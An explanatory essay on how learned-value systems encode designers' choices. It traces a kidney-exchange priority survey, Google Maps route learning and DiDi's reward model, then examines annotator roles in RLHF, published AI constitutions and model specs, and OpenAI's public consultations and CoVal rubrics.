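None of these proofs measures how large the effects are in practice. Gölz and colleagues designed their coin-flip population to be as unfavourable as possible, and real annotators agree about a great deal. Brodkey and colleagues made one of the few measurements, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained on those comparisons, and used other ratings to calculate how satisfied each group would be. Under Nash learning, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, meaning that the best single policy for that group would have given its members 28 per cent more satisfaction. Their own method reduced this to 1.08. These losses are real but far from unlimited, and coffee is an easier subject than politics or medical advice.

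For a chat assistant, the size of the loss would depend on how often annotators disagree, how strongly they feel when they do, and whether the same people keep being overruled. Developers could estimate some of this from their records. They would have to train the same system twice, changing only one choice, to find out how much that choice matters. Researchers have begun to do this with the rule for combining annotators' judgments.

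## Two learned-value systems traced decision by decision

Two research teams have published enough about their systems to show which parts of the result came from data and which came from the researchers' decisions. One team asked members of the public which patients should have priority for a kidney. The other used drivers' trips to work out which routes Google Maps should suggest.

### From a survey to a priority list for kidneys

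In a kidney exchange, patients whose donors are incompatible with them swap donors with other patients in the same position. Suppose three patient-donor pairs have joined. One patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while the other two have type B and donors of type A. The type A patient can swap with either of the others, so one type B patient will not get a kidney.

Several countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, use algorithms to find kidney swaps. The algorithm gives every possible transplant a weight and looks for the set of swaps with the highest total weight. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) write that a committee usually sets these weights in an "ad-hoc" and often opaque way. They wanted to estimate the weights from people's moral judgments.

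Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site that pays small sums for online tasks, to name four attributes of patients that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. They left the question open to limit their influence on the list. But the instructions gave age as an example, and they acknowledge that this probably led more people to mention it. They chose age because people had often named it in informal trials and because US policy already gave it some weight.

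Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and threw out attributes that the US exchange's algorithm already used. They considered only categories with more support than opposition. These eight qualified:

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Behavioural health, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, such as cancer prognosis | 44 | 9 |
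| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future, such as life expectancy | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept the top three, citing a "sharp drop-off" between general health and dependents. The counts do drop there, but they partly measure how easily an attribute comes to mind. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that 30 people might have approved of using criminal records if someone had asked them directly. Of the answers that mentioned dependents, 78 per cent were in favour of using them, not far below the 83 per cent for general health. Ranking the categories by that percentage would have put attitude first, based on six answers, and general health fifth. That would probably have been a worse rule, but the researchers could not determine from the survey answers which rule to use.

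Freedman and colleagues then turned three broad categories into descriptions of patients. Each fictional patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. They chose alcohol to represent behaviour because people can control their drinking and because it can contribute to kidney disease. The second survey therefore used drinking to represent even the first survey's answers about diet. The size of each contrast also matters, since a choice between patients aged 30 and 50 would presumably have made age look less important.

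These descriptions give eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people chose who should get the kidney in each pair, making 8,092 choices in total. The researchers pooled the choices and fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to them in two ways.

| Patient | Score fitted separately | Score built from the attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
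| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The scores here are the exponentials from that formula, so their ratios matter rather than their differences. In the right-hand column, being 70 multiplies a score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and cancer by 0.291. The published version of this column is misaligned with its row labels, which makes the two fits appear to disagree. Multiplying the factors gives the correct score for each row. A 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer, for example, should score 0.132 × 0.291, or 0.038. With the rows corrected, as they are here, both fits rank the patients identically.

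The researchers then decided how far to trust the scores. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose between solutions that reach that number. Nobody in the survey had compared, say, two favoured patients with three less favoured ones, so Freedman and colleagues thought it wrong to use the scores for such decisions. Putting the number of transplants first was therefore the researchers' own choice, and it also limits the damage that badly chosen weights could do.

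In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores. Every kind of patient had roughly that chance when the algorithm ignored the scores, but when it used them, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

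Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the order, and the results barely changed. So the 8,092 choices made little difference to who got a kidney beyond setting the order of the eight profiles. If youth, light drinking and the absence of cancer always count in a patient's favour, three fixed weights can produce only 12 such orders. The survey picked one of the 12 by establishing that age mattered most, then drinking, then cancer, and that age did not outweigh the other two combined. That order does reflect what the participants thought, but they could not have moved a parent of three up the list, because none of the 28 pairs mentioned children.

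The researchers did not hide any of this. They call the study a proof of concept and do not advocate using its weights. They say a real exchange would need expert medical advice, more than two values for age, and the involvement of patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. They also defend some restriction of the attributes, arguing that an algorithm given patients' race might have learned to use it.

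### Later studies of the same judgments

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, recombined the same 289 people's answers. She objected that a single list of scores always favours the most popular profile, even though some participants preferred others. Her model estimates how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Whenever a new pair joins the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws a random set of weights from that distribution and uses it to rank the patients who could receive the donor's kidney. The total number of matches stays about the same, but patients with unpopular profiles do better than under the single list and those with popular profiles do worse.

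Freedman also introduced a measure of success, the average position of each recipient's profile in the ranking drawn for their donor, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The new method scored 3.24, the single list 3.66, and matching without priorities 4.06. However, the comparison favours the new method because its algorithm chooses recipients using the same drawn rankings that are used to score it. Both papers use the same survey answers, which do not determine whether a patient's priority should depend on a random draw.

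Interviews have since tested the choice of attributes. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public, starting with an open question about what should matter and then asking about particular attributes. Almost everyone brought up age without prompting, which suggests that the example in the original survey did little harm. Dependents had more support than in the original count. Twelve of the 20 considered them relevant, while others were torn or thought that using them would be unfair to people without children. This was a small sample answering a different question, but the result is what one would expect if the drop-off partly reflected which attributes came to mind. Dependents have since returned in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares language models' choices with people's and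 describes patients by age, drinking and dependents.

The interviews also cast doubt on weighted sums. Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, some thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years, when the risk of dying on dialysis rises. A designer can build a threshold into a feature, but only after learning that people use one. Four participants changed their minds during the interview. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

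People also change their answers from day to day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed participants the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on pairs that divided opinion, and almost never on easy pairs. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found rates of 6 to 20 per cent among 404 participants. Models trained on each person's answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher, on average, for the least stable group than for the most stable.

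Some of these participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have been working out what they really thought. The choices alone don't show which, and the answer affects whether a developer should train on people's earlier or later judgments.

Participants in the original study judged each pair only once, so the study could not detect such changes. They probably didn't affect its ranking, because only the order of the average scores mattered, and occasional random switches narrow the gaps between those scores but usually don't reverse them. Freedman's second model is more vulnerable, because if people's priorities shift from one day to the next, a model fitted to a single day's answers will represent those shifts as lasting differences between people.

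### From trips to routes in Google Maps

Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google describe a much larger system in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). They applied inverse reinforcement learning to a road network with about 200 million segments.

For each segment, the system had a predicted travel time and properties such as distance, surface, speed limit, road type and changes of road name. The researchers mention scenery and safety among the things drivers care about, but neither is in the features they list. The most elaborate version of the reward avoids much of this problem by also learning a separate adjustment for individual road segments. If drivers avoid a street with a school, that street's reward can fall even though the system has no data about schools, but the adjustment does not record the reason.

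The demonstrations came from two weeks of trips by people using the app's active navigation mode. The researchers removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long. Several experts, each with at least five years' experience of curating routing databases, helped clean the data. The researchers describe the purpose as removing "noisy and sub-optimal routes". Calling a route sub-optimal requires an assumption about what the driver wanted. This is a small, practical case of the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. These filters would tend to remove a long scenic detour whether the driver was a commuter or a tourist, although it is good evidence only of the tourist's preferences.

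Barnes and colleagues used an existing Google formula as the starting point for the learned rewards. It added penalties for U-turns, unpaved roads and other apparent drawbacks to the predicted travel time. Engineers had tuned the penalties by hand, and Barnes and colleagues could not see all the features behind the formula. They also used it as the baseline to beat.

The researchers also had to choose a model of how drivers plan. They assumed that a driver weighs many possible routes over the next few segments and takes the best route after that. They tried several lengths for this horizon and found that ten segments gave the most accurate routes. So the researchers supplied the candidate models of behaviour and used the data to choose among them. They did this tuning in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila, Nottingham and Orlando, then trained the best configuration on driving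 data from the whole world.

The table compares the suggested routes with trips people took. Overlap is the number of road segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Reward, worldwide driving | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time only | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |

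The engineers' penalties had therefore raised the exact-match rate by about four percentage points, and learning added nearly seven more. Google advertises the second gain as a 15.9 per cent improvement, which is the relative figure. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in the test areas, the penalties had slightly lowered the rate, from 45.1 to 44.8 per cent, and the learned reward raised it to 55.6 per cent. This is good evidence that data can improve on a designer's guesses about what people want, though half of drivers' trips still did not match.

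In the test areas, which driving reward is better depends on whether routes are scored by exact match or by overlap. A neural network combined with the segment adjustments got 50.30 per cent of routes exactly right, against 49.26 per cent for the adjustments alone, but the adjustments alone scored slightly higher on overlap, at 70.95 per cent against 70.86. These margins are too small for the choice of metric to matter much. Barnes and colleagues report no significant gain in overlap over rival learning methods. They do claim significant gains in exact matches, but at a significance threshold of 12.2 per cent, which is unusually lenient compared with the 5 per cent used in most fields. The improvement over the hand-tuned formula is far larger and does not depend on that threshold.

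A harder problem is that people using navigation may have been following Google's own suggestions. This is an inference from how the researchers collected the trips. If it is right, a match partly reflects drivers following the app. That cannot be the whole explanation, because drivers who followed the hand-tuned formula would have matched it far more than 42.8 per cent of the time. But the live app also responds to traffic, while the experiment used fixed predictions of travel time, so some of what the system learned could be the app's routing patterns. Testing the system only on trips that departed from the suggested route would help separate drivers' own preferences from the app's influence.

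### What each team disclosed, and what the data overturned

An outsider can check much more of the kidney study than of Google's system. Freedman and colleagues published their simulation code, the counts for the categories they rejected, and the results with alternative weights. Anyone who disagrees with the cut after the third category can see what it excluded and run a new survey with dependents included. Google cannot release its users' trips, for privacy reasons, and even the researchers did not see all of the formula they started from. In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, the company's public announcement, Barnes (2023) reports "intuitive wins" in live experiments with users but gives no figures for them.

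The Google team, however, could test its reward by training on trips from some dates and predicting trips from others, so a bad reward would have led to bad predictions. Researchers can test whether a kidney survey predicts further survey answers, but no later event will show that a 70-year-old light drinker should have ranked above a 30-year-old heavy drinker. The stakes also differ, because patients can't ignore a ranking they dislike the way drivers can ignore a suggested route.

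Google's data also corrected errors in the company's map. The map marked a gated road in Nottingham as private property, so the app sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow street. Drivers kept using the gated road because the gate was almost never closed, and the system learned to recommend it. In Spokane, Washington, the system learned not to recommend a road that the map wrongly marked as drivable. Barnes suggests looking at the road segments where the learned and hand-tuned rewards differ most, which would show engineers where their assumptions may be wrong.

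Drivers were well placed to supply these corrections, which concerned facts about roads, but they are less suited to deciding whether a quiet street should carry through traffic. Its residents contribute to the reward only when they drive, so a popular shortcut past their houses would look like a success.

Before running the kidney survey, the researchers had labelled which value of each attribute they expected people to prefer. Here, the answers matched their expectations for all three attributes. The new information from the survey was the relative importance of the attributes, which a committee would otherwise have had to judge for itself.

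### Newer systems in use

Few deployments of inverse reinforcement learning have comparable documentation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, still gives Google Maps as a large-scale application, alongside research on taxi routes. Much of the newer work is at research scale. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fitted weights to 900 recorded moments from ten pairs of drivers. The researchers used their planning software to generate the options at each moment and treated the option closest to what the driver did as her choice. This makes the fitting manageable, but the driver may never have considered most of those options.

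The best-documented recent deployment, at the ride-hailing company DiDi, learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations. DiDi sometimes delays offering a trip to a driver in case a better match appears. Its engineers used to write the reward by hand, combining completed trips, cancellations, waiting and drivers' effort. *ALIGN-HOLD* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaced that hand-written reward with a reward model trained on the company's records, and the new system now runs across DiDi's Brazilian market.

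The software builds comparisons from past events, without asking passengers or drivers to compare anything. Its one rule is that a completed trip is better than a related attempt that failed. If one driver ignores a request and another completes it, the system treats the second match as preferred. Zhang and colleagues chose not to rank the kinds of failure because that would have brought back the hand-set trade-offs they wanted to remove. But the rule that completion is always better is also hand-written. When a driver completes a bad trip because she needs the money, the rule counts the trip as a success. The company also earns its money from completed trips.

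The designers also chose which records the system would learn from. They drew equally on comparisons that shared a request, a driver or a local market. They emphasised comparisons that were difficult for the model and discarded cases whose outcome seemed to depend mostly on chance. In a 28-day randomised trial in five Brazilian cities, the full system raised the trip completion rate by 0.57 per cent and drivers' income by 0.64 per cent compared with the old system.

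Zhang and colleagues also tested versions without some of these choices. Without the extra attention to difficult comparisons, completion rose by only 0.10 per cent and drivers' income fell by 0.26 per cent. Without the filter for chance outcomes, completion rose by 0.17 per cent and income fell by 0.37 per cent. These effects are small, but each decision about sampling or filtering the records determined whether drivers earned more or less than under the hand-written reward.

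## What developers' documents say about whose values are learned

Companies that build chat assistants seldom release their annotators' judgments, so outsiders cannot retrace their decisions as they can with the kidney study. But in many of their published research papers and policies, the companies explain whose judgment they want an assistant to follow. Their explanations have changed since 2022, partly because they now use written principles and AI models for some of the work that annotators did.

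### Extension, evidence and authority

Suppose annotators mark an answer as harmful but the company's researchers think it is fine. Whether the researchers should overrule them depends on the annotators' role. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three possible roles.

Annotators may apply the researchers' own views to more cases than the researchers have time for. Coyne calls this "extension", and it lets researchers overrule any judgment they disagree with. Annotators may instead supply evidence, because they know things the researchers don't. This evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a drug dosage is correct, or a community's opinions, such as whether people find a joke offensive. A disagreement then gives the researchers a reason to reconsider. Annotators may also have authority to decide as representatives of the public, in which case the researchers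 should act on their judgment even if it doesn't persuade them.

Each role calls for a different pipeline. The table puts Coyne's recommendations in simplified form.

| Role | Whom to choose | A typical question | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Against the designers' own labels, or against each other | One label is usually enough |
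| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Against each other | One label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement | Record how opinion divides |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement | Depends on what is fair |

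If 60 of 100 annotators call a joke offensive, a company using them to extend its own judgment can assume the other 40 misjudged what it wants, and label the joke offensive. A company that wants to know what the community thinks should record the 60–40 split, because the split is what it set out to measure. If the annotators have authority over the label, majority rule is the usual starting point. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. That defense is weaker when the same group loses every time.

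Being paid to rate a chatbot's answers does not by itself give anyone authority over the chatbot. Coyne argues that a group of annotators can have that authority if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to follow them, though he admits that developers seldom consent explicitly. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". His conditions leave open which population the group should represent. For example, a perfectly representative sample of Americans would have no obvious claim to decide what an assistant tells people in Kenya.

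Some of these roles conflict. A company that removes annotators who disagree with its staff will get annotations that better extend the staff's judgment, but it can no longer claim that the remaining annotators speak for the public. Coyne allows an exception for designers who want to follow the community's standards, or the facts. They should choose annotators who are good at judging those, even if the annotators disagree with them. He also thinks that evidence and authority can go together, as they do in a jury. People accept a jury's verdict both because juries are often right and because of how courts choose them.

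### What three companies told their annotators in 2022

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF, is the clearest example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), whom Coyne quotes, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They wrote the annotators' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also compared the rankings of applicants for the annotation work with their own, and generally rejected those who agreed less than 75 per cent of the time. They graded applicants' sample answers to sensitive prompts as well.

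Earlier OpenAI work had the same aim. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues gave annotators about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made themselves. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments".

If a company selects annotators because they agree with its researchers, and later finds that they do agree, it has learned very little about whether anyone else does. This doesn't matter if the annotators are only meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but it would matter a great deal if the company cited the agreement as a sign of public support.

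Anthropic's study of helpfulness and harmlessness, published the same year by Bai and colleagues, took nearly the opposite approach. The researchers said they did not want to prescribe what the two words meant and mostly let crowdworkers interpret them "as they see fit". They banned a few workers for very poor work but did not filter anyone out for disagreeing. They chose workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

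Coyne classifies this as evidence, since the researchers valued what the crowdworkers brought to the task. That seems roughly right, although Bai and colleagues gave the more modest reason that they left the words undefined because they were testing training techniques. A study of techniques can use almost any consistent judgments, but a company that released an assistant trained on the same data would need a further reason to think these crowdworkers' idea of harm was the right one.

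Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the crowdworkers also marked how strongly they favoured one answer over the other, on an eight-point scale. The researchers reduced each mark to a simple choice between the two answers before training, so the reward model received no information about the strength of the preference. Gölz and colleagues' proofs show why this could matter, since it is often impossible to tell from simple choices that a few people care intensely.

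For DeepMind's assistant Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues (2022) gave annotators written rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked whether particular replies broke them. Coyne counts this as evidence too, because whether a reply contains financial advice looks like a matter of fact. But the annotators were applying rules that somebody else had chosen. An annotator who thought that people without an accountant badly need financial advice could not express this when judging whether a reply broke the rule. Sparrow therefore seems closer to Coyne's exception, in which designers decide what matters and rely on annotators to detect it.

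Coyne's examples of authority come from research proposals. Gordon and colleagues (2022) developed jury learning, which models every annotator in a dataset separately and lets the developer decide which groups should determine the result and in what proportions. They acknowledged that no classifier can please everyone, so "we have to make a choice". But a developer who picks the jury also determines much of the verdict. By Coyne's own standard, these juries would have authority only if they were random or representative, which the method doesn't require.

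### When the description doesn't match the pipeline

Coyne uses "misattribution" for cases where a developer's public account of its pipeline contradicts itself or doesn't match how the pipeline works. For example, a company might announce that the public decides what its assistant treats as harmful, while coaching annotators towards the company's own view and dropping those who resist. If the assistant then did damage, the public would appear partly responsible, although the company had made most of the decisions. Coyne compares this to agency laundering, in which someone avoids responsibility for a decision by attributing it to a process they set up.

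This criticism hardly applies to the InstructGPT researchers, who said outright that the preferences were theirs, but Coyne finds smaller inconsistencies in their paper and in Anthropic's. The InstructGPT researchers asked applicants for annotation work how well they could recognise speech that would be sensitive for different groups, which makes sense only if annotators know something the researchers don't. Anthropic's researchers left crowdworkers to their own interpretations but kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases with them. Coyne accepts that the channel may have been necessary in practice.

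Vague instructions cause a related problem. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't say whose idea of harmless to use. One annotator might apply company policy, another her own conscience, and a third her guess about what most people think. The reward model learns from a mixture of the three. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. If he is right, some of that disagreement comes from how they interpret the instructions rather than from their values.

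Coyne argues that annotators can have real authority even though designers recruit them, write their questions and decide how to count their answers, because people with authority can delegate it. Governments, for example, set up independent agencies, some of which supervise the government itself. Designers could similarly choose the values and the counting rule, start the process, and then not interfere.

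This shows that a developer could bind itself. When a government delegates authority to an agency, a law typically fixes the agency's powers, and the government has to change that law in public to take them back. An AI company that dislikes its annotators' decisions can collect new data or adjust the weighting without telling anyone. To delegate authority meaningfully, it would have to announce in advance what it will do with the results and let outsiders check that it did.

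### Principles written for a model to apply

AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons, is much cheaper than human feedback. Early studies cited by Coyne found that it did about as well or better on benchmarks. In 2022 another Anthropic team led by Bai proposed Constitutional AI, in which the model follows principles that the designers choose.

An instruction to annotators can be as general as "avoid harmfulness", because each annotator supplies the rest. Coyne observes that constitutional principles tend to be more specific, so they contain more of their writers' preferences. The model still has to interpret them, using what it absorbed about words and their uses from an enormous amount of text. Coyne treats writing the principles as extension and the model's interpretation as something like evidence, though he cannot say whether that interpretation reflects community standards,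 independent moral thinking or some of each. When a pipeline relies entirely on feedback from a model applying such principles, the judgment that annotators used to exercise passes to the people who wrote the principles and those who chose and trained the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents of this kind, and both companies say that the documents express their own intentions. Anthropic presents *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for its assistant Claude, and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The constitution is written mainly for Claude. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which announced the current version, Anthropic says it set out its intentions and the reasons for them.

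Anthropic credits many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models. One of the human authors, Anthropic employee Joe Carlsmith, discussed such documents at Yale Law School, stressing that he spoke only for himself (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). Anthropic had presumably trained the models on its earlier principles, so their suggestions are not an independent check on its views.

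OpenAI writes its document, the Model Spec, mainly for people. OpenAI (2024) based the first draft on documentation it already used, its research and experience, and work in progress. Dozens of employees had contributed text by the time OpenAI published *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments, including research, safety, legal and communications, comment on the proposals. A group from across the company approves the final version.

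The three goals at the start of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) are to empower users and developers, prevent serious harm, and maintain the company's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". Stating a commercial interest so plainly next to ethical aims is unusual. Annotators' instructions could serve the same interest, and if the company kept them private, someone reading the resulting comparisons would probably never notice this.

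The Spec also ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules from OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from developers who build on its models, instructions from users, and finally guidelines that a user can override by implication. Someone who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as it can at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

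### The case for openly authored values

OpenAI's main argument for writing values down is that people can then dispute them. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it insists on discussing the ethics first. Someone who thinks the assistant should raise the ethics can point to that example and argue against it. If the same behaviour had emerged from thousands of annotators' choices, a critic couldn't tell whether the company intended it. OpenAI adds that published rules constrain the company, because it has to make changes explicit.

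Someone has to make these choices. OpenAI says that judgments about being "helpful and safe" are inherently value-laden, and that "intelligence alone" cannot determine which trade-offs to make. A model that can solve harder equations still needs a value judgment to decide whether to help with the tobacco plan. OpenAI's position seems correct, and it is striking from a company that trains models on human feedback, because it rules out the idea that enough data and a good enough model would make the company's judgment unnecessary.

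Coyne adds two reasons for letting developers decide. First, extension keeps the company responsible for what its assistant does, so there is someone to hold to account. Second, companies have some right to decide how their own products speak. Whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer, and he sees no moral need to consult the public about it.

But a company can be completely open about its values and still have no right to impose them. If the committee that sets priorities in a kidney exchange published its weights and reasons, patients would have better grounds for complaint, but they would still have no vote. Coyne warns that extension risks "elitism and paternalism" because it leaves decisions to an arbitrary few. A right to choose a product's tone also doesn't cover everything the product says. He would let the public decide whether an assistant should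 take a position on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, even though the question has a factual answer. He would consult community standards on what counts as offensive, and people who know the facts on drug dosages.

OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. When announcing its 2025 consultation, it wrote that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Its usual answer is to leave choices to users. It argues that training models to follow its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The ranking of instructions reduces how much the company decides about a single conversation, but OpenAI still decides which rules are root rules, and users can't turn a root rule into a guideline if they think it should be one.

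Dividing questions up, as Coyne recommends, leaves a similar difficulty, because somebody has to judge whether a question is about style or politics, and how to weigh accuracy against offence when they conflict. Coyne rightly says that one can also ask whether those decisions call for extension, evidence or authority, but somebody has to answer that too, and at present the developer does.

### Asking the public

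Developers can give outsiders more influence by letting them choose the principles. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, which Huang and colleagues presented in 2024, as a version of Constitutional AI in which a group selected as representative or otherwise legitimate, rather than the designers, chooses the principles. The model then extends that group's judgments instead of the company's. He thinks the method probably mixes authority and evidence. Of the methods he surveys, it gives the public the most direct influence over the text, although the developer still has to decide whom to invite and which model will interpret the result.

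OpenAI has consulted people about an existing document instead. In early 2025 it was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and it reported a larger exercise that August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

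OpenAI showed each participant between five and 20 prompts it had selected, on subjects where people might reasonably want different behaviour. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four possible replies to each prompt, gave their reasons and rated criteria for a good reply. They could also add their own criteria. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

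OpenAI's summary of this result, that people "largely agree with the Spec", goes further than the evidence. Participants agreed with a model's rankings of particular replies, and OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Some of the 80 per cent could therefore reflect that earlier training rather than the Spec. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec would give an idea of how much.

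OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

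Staff then reviewed the proposals internally against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that a single conversation doesn't reveal. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted, which clarified an existing rule without changing its principle. The old text permitted "general persuasive political content" that was not manipulative, and the new text permits political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign it concerns.

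According to the same summary, many participants favoured allowing political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its existing intentions but put it off, saying it needed more research and safeguards.

These grounds are reasonable, because someone ranking four replies to one prompt has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million tailored messages. But they also show that participants supplied evidence while OpenAI kept the authority to decide. The company had said that a proposal to change a rule was less likely to succeed the higher that rule ranked among its instructions, so the public had the least chance of changing the rules that users cannot override. Since OpenAI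 disclosed this, the consultation isn't a serious case of misattribution, but it would become one if the company later cited it as proof that the public had chosen its rules.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the consultation with several improvements in the September 2025 version. The notes for the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no further public consultation, although the company said in March 2026 that it was still investing in the approach. It is unclear how often a developer should consult the public. Many of the teams that OpenAI funded to experiment with democratic input found that public opinion changed frequently, sometimes from day to day, much as people's answers about kidney patients did.

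### From a crowd's comments to four criteria

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), in which they used criteria written by participants to build a rubric for each prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. Grading an answer with a rubric produces a number, so developers can use rubrics as a reward in training. Hitzig and colleagues present their rubrics mainly as a way to measure how far a model's behaviour is from what people want. The steps they took to write them are unusually well documented.

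Participants rated each criterion they saw from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things the assistant should avoid. Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, contradictory or too subjective, such as a request to "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. For a shorter version, models and human reviewers merged overlapping criteria and kept the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other, up to four per prompt.

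A prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal shows the effect of this pruning. Some participants wanted the assistant to stick to economics unless the user asked for moral or religious commentary. Others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or assess how polygyny affects women. The four final criteria require a neutral tone, factual and cited economic advantages, simple analogies, and a mention of gender equality. An answer that covered only economics would therefore lose a quarter of the marks for omitting gender equality, but none for omitting Islam. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

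In another prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants on balance favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that avoided scolding. The short rubric includes neither criterion as written. Under that rubric, the assistant should warn about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of having women in leadership, and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men.

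Scoring with the full list required a different decision. Each criterion that an answer satisfies contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average contributes 10 points, which is 5 times the fourth root of 16. Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so each of those has only one rating, from the person who wrote it. If she rated it 10, it also contributes 10 points, so one enthusiast counts as much as 16 moderate supporters. With a square root instead, the 16 people's criterion would contribute 20 points to her 10. With no adjustment for the number of raters, it would contribute only 5. The ratings don't determine which formula to use. Hitzig and colleagues say their formula is not necessarily the best, and they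 released the full data so that others could try alternatives.

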